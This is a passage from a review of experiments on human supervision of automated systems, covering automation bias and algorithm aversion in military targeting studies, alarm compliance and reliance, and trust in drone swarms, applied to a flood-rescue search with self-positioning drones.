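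Neglect benevolence depends on how the drones coordinate, so a fire service would need to test for it in its own system. If the flood drones are still spreading out after a change to the importance map, a supervisor who repaints the map to close a gap may be correcting one that was about to close on its own. Her correction then stays on the map and pulls the drones out of place. She has lost control in this sense if she can't tell a swarm that is settling from one that has failed, since she will interrupt the first and wait too long for the second. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to time their commands almost optimally. Displays that show how close the robots are to agreement can also help. Some commands can't wait for agreement, though. If a rescue helicopter is approaching, the supervisor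 needs a command that clears its path at once, even if that disrupts the formation.

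## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's identification

Fan-out estimates how many seconds a supervisor has for each drone, but not how well she uses that time to judge the drone's markers. Most legal and ethical writers on military AI expect automation bias to reduce human approval to a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often repeat this claim without evidence and overlook research that found algorithm aversion when the stakes were high.

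Several experiments test a simple case in which one person judges one thing, a machine gives its own judgement, and the researchers record what the person does next.

### How often people give up a right answer

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets in May 2025 at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey of nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

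Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, a teammate offered an opinion after the participant's first answer, and the participant could keep or change that answer. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

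Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. Whether this means both groups were far more prone to aversion to the algorithm than to bias towards it depends on which trials the percentages are based on.

All four figures are shares of all the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, which completely hid one of the aircraft's features, because participants could not have checked the advice. The advice should have been wrong in about half of the easier rounds, and only those rounds gave people a chance to follow wrong advice. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rates of following wrong advice, to 8% and 18%. The paper's adjusted predictions, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public,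 are higher because they come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice. The model also allows for age, sex, practice scores and participants' background in and attitudes to AI.

The figures for rejecting correct advice appear to count everyone who did not switch answers, including people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. If each group did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, although the timed rounds were easier, the published counts give the estimates in the last two rows of this table.

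| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Right first answers given up when the advice was wrong | roughly 10% | roughly 35% |
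| Wrong first answers put right when the advice was correct | roughly half | roughly a fifth |

The estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But they suggest that the cadets were better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, which the nearly equal "aversion" rates obscure.

An older experiment at the University of California, Merced, found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had warned that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing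 whether to fire a simulated missile.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. The figures imply that people gave up about 72% of their wrong answers and about 53% of their right ones, so what they remembered still had some influence on when they switched. If they had switched regardless of what they remembered, their accuracy would have dropped to 46%.

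On this common scale, wrong advice made the cadets lose roughly one right answer in ten, the young members of the public one in three, and the Merced participants one in two.

### Was it a mistake to switch?

The Merced participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but they had no way of knowing that. Suppose a person is right with probability $p$ and an adviser with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. If there are only two possible answers and the two disagree, the chance that the person is right is

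$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + a(1-p)}$$

When a person who is right 72% of the time ($p$ = 72%) disagrees with an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the person has only a 22% chance of being right and should switch. If the adviser is also right 72% of the time, the chance is 50%, and either choice is reasonable. The Merced robot was in fact right half the time, so its disagreement contained no information, and the person's chance of being right was still 72%.

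Nobody told the participants how often the robot was right, and they received no feedback that would have shown them. Anyone who assumed the robot was about as accurate as they were had no reason to prefer their own answer. Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, which fairly describes how much the robot's advice harmed accuracy, but it is less clear that the participants reasoned badly. The same is largely true of the public in the aircraft study, who did little better than chance in practice and had some reason to welcome a second opinion.

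This means a fire service supervisor would benefit more from knowing the detector's local error rate than from a general warning about automation bias. If she knows that 15% of markers in these conditions turn out to be people, she can weigh a marker against what she sees in the thumbnail. Without that figure, even a careful supervisor has to guess how reliable the markers are.

### Advice from a machine and from a person

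Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched their answers about as often on a human analyst's advice as on an algorithm's, and that the public switched only slightly more often for the algorithm. The first Merced experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether a confident colleague would have misled people as badly.

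For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no automation bias.

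Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources. The abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

This is the strongest evidence here against the rubber-stamp prediction, because the study had a large military sample and the software resembled a real system. But the experiments measured willingness to approve strikes, and a preference for human sources does not show whether people approved too many strikes or too few. Soldiers who hesitate over a machine's target may be right to do so. Closing the gap between willingness to accept the software's recommendations and willingness to accept the officers' is an improvement only if the software's deserve as much confidence. An explanation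 that made people more willing to accept a bad recommendation from the software would also close the gap. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

The description of the adviser can even reverse people's preference between a human and an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the full nine-country survey. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested. When the adviser was described as still in training, an algorithm swayed them more than a human did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a half-finished algorithm to do better than a half-trained person.

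People also seem to distinguish between asking a machine what something is and asking it what they ought to do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, compared robot and human advisers on ethical dilemmas. Several participants questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die. These comments can't show how much the advice influenced them, because people may find their own reasons for a choice that the robot prompted.

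In the flood, the supervisor may accept the software's identification of a marker as a person but reject its ranking of whom to rescue first. Designers should probably show the two separately, because with a single "priority" score she could not accept the identification without also accepting the ranking.

### When labels make no difference

Some experiments found little sign of either bias or aversion. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports shooting simulations run in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee controlled a remote gun with a mouse and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared near the trainee's colleagues and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee was to fire only after positively identifying hostile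 intent. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those object-recognition software produces, and others had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the first 54 trainees had seen the weapons too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

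One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model gives trainees a 94% chance of deciding correctly if he held a rifle and a 32% chance if he held the camera, which means they would usually have shot the man with the camera. Correct labels might have prevented many of these mistakes, but they brought no measurable improvement.

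Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two explanations for the same results. The briefing had told trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. People may also prefer what they see themselves to second-hand information. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting later labels after they noticed the first wrong one.

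The null result is less informative for the blurred clips, because 27 people are too few to rule out a useful effect of labels in poor light. For a man in military clothing with a rifle, the model's estimate of the share of right decisions rose from 70% without a label to 90% with a correct one, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

An older US Army test used qualified drone operators but had even fewer participants. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 operators who each completed an hour-long simulated mission. While they searched for an important target, a second system alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or rule out with the drone's camera. The alerts were 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

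The two groups gave similar answers on both of the main trust questionnaires. On single questions, operators with the better system rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to believe it over themselves when unsure. Tired operators seemed to distinguish most sharply between the good system and the poor one, although tired people might be expected to accept whatever the machine offers. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The researchers wanted 34 participants but lost some recruits to pandemic restrictions. The results are also self-reported, and an operator can give the system a low trust score and still confirm a false alert.

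### Whether experience helps

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They scored about 9,000 adults on their knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. When an algorithm gave the advice, the predicted chance of people switching their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

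A switch could be a correction or a mistake, so the fall from 25% to 16% might reflect better judgement or just stubbornness. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the scale represents few people. When Kahn and colleagues later looked only at wrong advice, AI background had no significant effect. But their model would not have detected a rise followed by a fall, and their participants were all young and university-educated.

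The cadets' advantage is therefore hard to explain. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were American, while the public came from nine countries, and the cadets took the test three years later, after AI tools had become far more common. The researchers argue that the delay matters little because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI. The task indeed requires none, but people's attitudes to an algorithm's advice may well have changed since 2022, so the public's rates are best treated as evidence about people at that time.

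One result does fit the training explanation. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in training, but the description made almost no difference to the matched public. People with calibrated trust should rely more on an adviser when there is evidence that it is reliable, as the cadets did. However, the only evidence they had was a sentence in the instructions, and it was misleading because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. A fire service that tells supervisors its detector is "extensively tested" could lead well-trained people to rely on it too much if the tests took place in clear weather.

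Experience with a particular system may matter more than general knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser can't recreate months of working with a detector that has nearly always been right, so short experiments may underestimate automation bias in experienced operators, especially when conditions change.

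### What soldiers say about trust

Surveys are cheaper than simulations for studying trust, and they can reach officers who have no time for an experiment. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) studied US military cadets' attitudes to AI in future war. Lushenko (2025) followed with a conjoint experiment in the US military. This type of survey varies several features of a described system at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

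The West Point cadets gave similarly mixed answers. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

However, the groups had almost the same overall trust, averaging 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow it either. A service that chose its supervisors with a trust questionnaire would have learned very little about how they would respond to a false marker.

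People's accounts of their own behaviour can be just as misleading. Trainees who watched the blurred Australian clips said that 38% of correct labels had helped their decision and that 45% of wrong ones had harmed it, but neither kind of label had a significant effect on their decisions. They may have noticed a label, felt reassured or confused, and then done what they would have done anyway. Most also remained confident when they were wrong, so asking a supervisor whether she is sure is a poor way to find her mistakes.

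Surveys are still useful for learning which systems officers would accept and what oversight they would expect, but they are a poor substitute for measuring what people do when the machine is wrong.

### Why the results clash

The studies asked people to do different things with different evidence, and counted different responses.

| Study | Could people check the machine's reading? | What the researchers measured |
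|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds, by comparing the aircraft with a guide | Switching to a wrong answer, and not switching to a right one |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the symbol had disappeared | Switching after random disagreement |
| *Black Box Warfare* | More so when they had fuller information | Willingness to approve a strike, by source |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, by watching the stranger, though less well in blurred clips | Right decisions to shoot or hold fire |
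| Wilson and colleagues | Yes, with the drone's camera | Mainly stated trust |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes in easier rounds, not always in harder ones | Any change of answer |

The ability to check probably explains most of the difference between Merced and the other studies. Comparisons within the studies support this. Merced participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who switched. In the nine-country survey, people switched more often in the harder rounds. People seem to rely on the machine when their own evidence is weak. This is reasonable if the machine has better evidence, but dangerous if it is using the same poor evidence.

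Time pressure matters partly because it limits what people can see. The Merced participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so extra time gave them nothing to check. The Australian clips ran for about 20 seconds, and some trainees felt no urgency at all. An extra ten seconds would help a supervisor who has a clear thumbnail, but more time would tell her nothing new if she has only a marker and a score.

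High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. The Israeli participants became more averse to the software as expected civilian harm rose, but most Merced participants deferred to the robot even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. A preference for whichever answer avoids killing may help reconcile the two results. Merced participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified the target as civilian. In *Black Box Warfare*, distrust of the software and reluctance to kill would both lead participants to withhold approval, so it is hard to separate their effects.

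In a flood, caution and distrust of the detector would push a supervisor toward opposite decisions. Ignoring a marker could leave someone to drown, so a cautious supervisor might send boats to weak markers even if she distrusted the detector. Algorithm aversion measured in decisions about strikes therefore may not protect a rescue service from automation bias. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a rescue, but a service could check it by giving the same people the same pictures with two different tasks.

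The dispute over whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion is partly about wording, because the same person can follow a machine too readily on pictures she can't judge and ignore it on pictures where it could help her. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, and probably no less willing to take good advice, so reducing one tendency need not increase the other. A fire service needs to know how many correct markers its supervisors dismiss and how many false ones they accept, in the conditions where they will work.

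### When the drone has also chosen the view

These results apply best to a supervisor who has a marker, a usable thumbnail and a few seconds to decide. Even then, the exact rates are not a reliable guide, because advice in the aircraft and Merced experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas about 85% of the alerts in the worked flood case were false. A supervisor who has dismissed 50 alerts caused by tarpaulins may respond more like the Australian trainees after their first wrong label than like someone meeting a robot for the first time.

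The supervisor's position also differs from that of the participants because the machine selects her evidence. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they miss something the machine never flagged. When no advice arrived, participants had no second chance to answer, so the study could not measure whether the lack of advice made them careless. The experiments help to predict how the supervisor responds to the 118 alerts in the worked case, but they provide almost no evidence about how she treats the tiles without an alert.

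In a related argument about military targeting, Talbert (2026) says in *The Triage Trap* that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options reach a commander before anyone weighs them. This is not an experimental result, but it points to a gap in the experiments, because a commander could judge every option on the screen without bias and never learn that a better one was missing.

Self-positioning also weakens the supervisor's check on markers that do appear. In most of the experiments, participants saw the evidence before the machine gave its opinion, and the machine had no influence over what they saw. A drone supervisor, however, sees a picture taken from a place the software chose, and may see it only because something in it resembled a person. Suppose drone 2 photographs a tarpaulin ten times, and in one frame a fold looks like an arm. The software sends her only that frame, and she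 agrees that it looks like an arm.

An operator's agreement with the detector is weaker evidence than it seems if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and the two possible answers are equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64 / 0.68). If they misjudge the same pictures, they are right in only 80%, so the operator's check adds nothing. A log would record human confirmation in both cases, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

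The amount of material a machine produces can also shape decisions. Shereshevsky describes work with Yuval Shany on a risk that would exist even without automation bias. A human-led process might identify 100 lawful military targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Commanders may then attack far more of them, although the law permits such attacks but does not require them. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without the software would show more restraint. In a flood, a steady supply of plausible markers could keep every boat busy. Even if each trip were justified, no boat would be left to check the streets where the detector had found nothing.

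A second look at a doubtful marker helps more from a different angle, but the supervisor has to be able to ask for one. The US Army operators could point the camera themselves, but participants in the aircraft, Merced and Australian studies had to judge what they were given. If a supervisor presses "look again" on a self-positioning drone, she might get another picture from the angle that produced the mistake. The second picture would be a better check on the first if she could choose the direction, or if the software had to move the drone at least a set distance around the object.

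A fire service could use recorded flights to run an experiment closer to its own problem. It would show one group of supervisors the pictures the software selected, and another group pictures of the same places from angles the software had not chosen. It would then compare how many false markers each group accepted. For some streets, it would also delete the marker for a real person and count how many supervisors asked for another look before they declared the street searched.

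## Experiments with people supervising several drones

With four drones in the air, the supervisor can't spend long on any one thumbnail. She checks markers as they appear. Between markers, she talks to boat crews, watches batteries and assumes that the unmarked streets are empty. Researchers who study warning systems measure how people respond when an alarm stays silent as well as when it sounds.

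### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply when they leave the building because it goes off, and rely on it when they stay because it hasn't. The flood supervisor complies when she sends a boat to a marker, and relies when she sends none to an unmarked street.

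In two experiments reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006), 32 and 24 people flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures, with an imperfect computer aid to warn them of the failures. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse handling of failures. Misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, presumably because people could not trust the aid's silence and kept checking for failures. A 2005 study by Wickens, Dixon and two colleagues tracked where people looked. They looked less at the ground when the aid tended to miss failures, and were slower to look at the gauges after an alert when it tended to give false alarms.

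Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent. If so, a fire service could lower its detection threshold and accept more false markers, and the supervisor would become only somewhat less ready to act on markers.

Another experiment the same year suggests that the harm is greater. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a joystick task and an awkward gauge to watch, with no drone involved. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. A quarter of the students had no aid. Each of the others had an aid that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms or missed 32 failures, and knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

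| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Students who agreed with a false alert | – | – | 35% | – |
| Students who agreed with a wrong silence | – | – | – | 5% |

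Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond to a failure as students with no aid, and they were less accurate. They also did worse on the joystick task while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting the aid's silence). Misses reduced only reliance, and students whose aid missed failures responded immediately when an alert sounded. Each group had eight students or fewer, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

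Students caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, which they could do because the gauge was on their screen. The flood supervisor has no such gauge, so if she stops relying on the absence of alerts from the detector, she has to ask for raw pictures or send a boat to look.

### When misses are as easy to notice as false alarms

Dixon and colleagues thought that false alarms might do more damage than misses partly because they are more conspicuous. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses were made as noticeable as its false alarms. According to Yamani's slides on the experiment, one version of the aid was always right and three were right 70% of the time. Of those three, one leaned towards false alarms and one towards misses.

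People complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms, as the older theory predicts. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both. This fits the idea that visibility caused some of the extra damage in the 2006 experiment, though the two tasks were too different to compare directly. Yamani also reports that trust grew during the session only with the perfect aid, and acknowledges that an error rate of about 30% is unrealistically high.

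In the flood search, unlike in the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, the supervisor sees the false markers but not the misses. Her compliance will probably fall over the afternoon, but her reliance may stay high because she has seen no reason to doubt the drones when they mark nothing. That would be a bad combination with a detector like the YOLO11n that Venkat and Anjali tested in new locations, which missed about half the people. A service could show her some of the misses by marking on her map every person a boat crew finds in a street the drones had already covered.

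### Two drones change course at once

Neither kind of aid chose where a drone flew. DroneResponse drones change course by themselves when they detect a person or mist. An early study of these drones by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang resembles the flood search more closely than the alarm experiments do.

The researchers first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students. When several events happened at once, 83% could not understand or check them all. The researchers then reduced the display to a short label beside each drone, showing what it had detected and what it was doing. A larger box with video frames opened only when the drone's confidence was low.

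The researchers tested the new version on 78 crowd workers without drone experience and seven experts with one to five years of it, whom they found through their own contacts. (They started with 109 crowd workers, and the exclusions they list would leave 75, not 78.) Each crowd worker watched one of five recordings, about 90 seconds long, and the experts watched all five. The recording froze after a drone had explained itself, and the viewers answered questions about what was happening.

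| What happened in the recording | Crowd workers' answers about the mission that were right | Median workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person | 23% | 66 |
| One drone flew lower and slower in real mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Two events, one misread, short explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| Two events, one misread, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
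| Two events, both reported correctly, one drone asked for help | 49% | 74 |

With short explanations, 64% of crowd workers were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses. With detailed explanations, 48% were. If the workers divided evenly, about 16 people saw each recording, so the gap could be a matter of two or three people and could easily be chance. The more worrying result is what the detail drew attention to. Among those who got it, 87% noticed the report of mist, but only 25% recognised that the other drone had found a person and switched from searching to tracking. (That 25% is hard to square with the 48% who supposedly understood both drones' actions.)

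Five of the seven experts also believed that the falsely detected person was there. With so few participants, the true error rate among such experts could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. In the recording with two events and short explanations, only two of the seven noticed that one drone had acted on a mistake.

For the recording of the mistaken person, 81% of the crowd workers tried to check, either by looking at the drone's video or by mentioning that they wanted to. But that recording also drew ten of the 15 complaints about recognising objects in the video, so having the video was evidently not enough. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of crowd workers looked at both videos.

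People did much better when an alert showed that a drone needed help. In the last recording, a blinking icon indicated that one drone needed manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed it and said they would have taken over. Software can raise this kind of alarm when it detects a fault, but not when it misidentifies an object as a person with high confidence, which is when the supervisor most needs to step in.

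Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study can't establish this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. Mist is also easier to recognise in a video than a small object on the ground, which may explain the low score for the mistaken person.

The missions were recordings, so participants could not redirect a drone or ask for another look. The study therefore tested awareness rather than control. People who could intervene might have looked harder, or they might have been so busy with one drone that they noticed even less about the others.

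### Explanations that raise agreement

A more recent experiment did include people who got no explanation, although none of the participants supervised a drone in flight. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning to audit 20 alerts from software that looks for attacks on drone networks. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second also had a dashboard of charts showing which measurements had led to the verdict, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

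The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the software's stated confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

Both kinds of explanation made people agree with the software more often. The average agreement rate was 74% with no explanation, 86% with the dashboard and 89% with the chatbot. Accuracy also rose, from 62% with no explanation to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. But when the software was wrong, people given explanations were much less likely to keep a right answer. They kept it 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

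A participant who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored about the same, and the dashboard group only slightly higher. Agreeing with the software helped in this experiment because it was more accurate than the unaided participants. In the worked flood case, where 15% of alerts are right, agreeing with every alert would send most boats to places where there is nobody.

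The chatbot group rated their understanding at 3.78 and the dashboard group at 3.68, so people had little sense of how differently they were behaving. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the software's verdict without checking. That is plausible, but their statistical tests compare all three groups together and don't compare the chatbot group directly with the dashboard group. Each person also saw only six wrong verdicts, and may have started with the right answer on even fewer.

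The result gives some indirect support to Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's suspicion about explanations. It is also a reason for caution about the Israeli targeting experiments, in which explanations made soldiers less averse to software. When a detection is doubtful, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend an explanation that encourages the operator to inspect the video and confirm or reject the drone's report. They expect this to work better than a confidence score, but have not tested it. Nguyen and colleagues similarly want displays that make people stop and check before they accept an answer.

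Either approach takes time, and a person supervising several drones has little to spare. A fire service might reserve the extra check for detections that would make a drone leave its search area, since those disrupt the search even if no boat is sent.

### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the rest

If one drone repeatedly marks tarpaulins by mistake, the supervisor may lose trust in that drone alone or in all the drones. Psychologists call the second response the pull-down effect.

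*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots watched the drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to carry out a strike. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone.

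The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it added to their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference. Lyons warned that this was one small study and that others need to repeat it. With a sample of 13, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found that people trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone was unreliable. Participants monitored two drones on their way to their destinations while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. The experiment varied whether a drone was 60% or 90% reliable and whether its errors were misses or false alarms.

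Expertise may explain the difference, as Lyons and colleagues' interpretation would suggest, but the tasks may matter as much. The fighter pilots had to pick one of four drones, which gave them a strong reason to judge each separately. A flood supervisor rarely has to choose the best drone, so she may form a single opinion of the whole fleet.

An operator who sees drone 2 make errors is sometimes right to trust drone 3 less. If drone 2 has a dirty lens, its errors are not evidence about drone 3. But if the detector fails when there is glare on the water, every drone that runs it will make the same errors over the same water. Suppose a working drone is right 90% of the time and a faulty one 60%, and she thinks the two explanations are equally likely. She should then expect drone 3 to be right 75% of the time, even if she has not seen it make an error. Basing trust in each drone only on its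 own errors is well calibrated only when the drones' faults are separate.

Neither experiment tested this, because neither varied whether the drones shared a fault. A display could help by showing which drones run the same detector and which are flying in the same light.

### How trust follows recent finds

A supervisor's trust also changes during a mission. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these changes with an equation fitted to data from 51 people. Each participant supervised a ring of simulated drones that searched a square 50 km across for 30 survivors. Participants could set the ring's radius between 1 and 10 km. A wide ring moved faster, but the drones confirmed survivors more reliably when several of them passed close by. The participants also did subtraction problems and reported whenever their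 trust rose or fell.

The core of the model is

$$T_{k+1} = a\,T_k + b\,P_k + g$$

where $T_k$ is the person's trust at step $k$ and $P_k$ is how fast the drones have been finding survivors lately, compared with a rate based on the whole mission so far. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $g$ take one set of values when recent performance is below that comparison rate and another when it is above. This allows trust to fall faster than it recovers, or the reverse.

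Williams and colleagues classed 59.2% of the participants as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8.2% as optimistic. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49 rather than 51. When the researchers tested the model on a second session, its worst prediction errors for the pessimistic and optimistic groups were smaller than those of models fitted to each individual. This is probably because a person's first session was a poor guide to their second.

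The labels may oversimplify the participants' behaviour. In the pessimistic group's equations $b$ is negative, which, taken literally, means that a faster rate of finds slightly lowers trust. The optimistic group has only four people.

The more serious problem for a search is that $P_k$ depends only on survivors found, not on those missed. Someone whose trust followed this equation with a positive $b$ would trust the drones more over a crowded street than over an empty one, even with the same detector. Drones that follow an importance map would make this worse, because they would find survivors quickly in the most promising streets and fewer later, so trust would rise and then fall.

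Williams and colleagues plan to have the drones' software estimate the supervisor's trust and guide that trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". The software would first need a way to determine how much trust is appropriate. In a flood, that depends largely on missed detections, which nobody can count during the search.

### What people say about trust and what they do

The model treats people's reports of their own trust as accurate. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, these reports were somewhat related to behaviour. According to Yamani, trust helped explain the effect of the aid's errors on compliance, but not their effect on reliance.

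A US Army experiment found no connection. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators on a simulator that did not involve drones. The aviators had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems at the same time. They could hand any of these jobs to automation whenever they liked, and the simulator suggested doing so when their performance slipped. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, with automation that was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

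Neither participants' general attitude to automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability. The kind of job mattered far more. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the simulator suggested automation, they were more likely to accept if their workload was high. They left automation on for longer when they had chosen it themselves.

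A study of seventeen people can't rule out a modest effect of trust, and 70% reliability may have been good enough for these jobs. Still, monitoring was the job the aviators handed over least, but in the flood search an onboard filter takes roughly that job from the supervisor without her consent, and she can't switch it off when she would rather look for herself.

Automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every extra 10% of the time they used it, but they did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. Before a fire service gives a supervisor more drones because the software does more of the work, it should check whether the software has freed any of the supervisor's attention.

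### Fleets of five, ten and fifteen

*FleetScape* tested how much attention it takes to supervise a fleet. Six pilots, five of them licensed, inspected simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones in seven-minute missions. Their headsets showed a three-dimensional model of the site, with a small flat map and a status board alongside. The drones flew their inspections automatically, while the pilots dealt with lost GPS signals, collision warnings and rerouting. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening and what would happen next.

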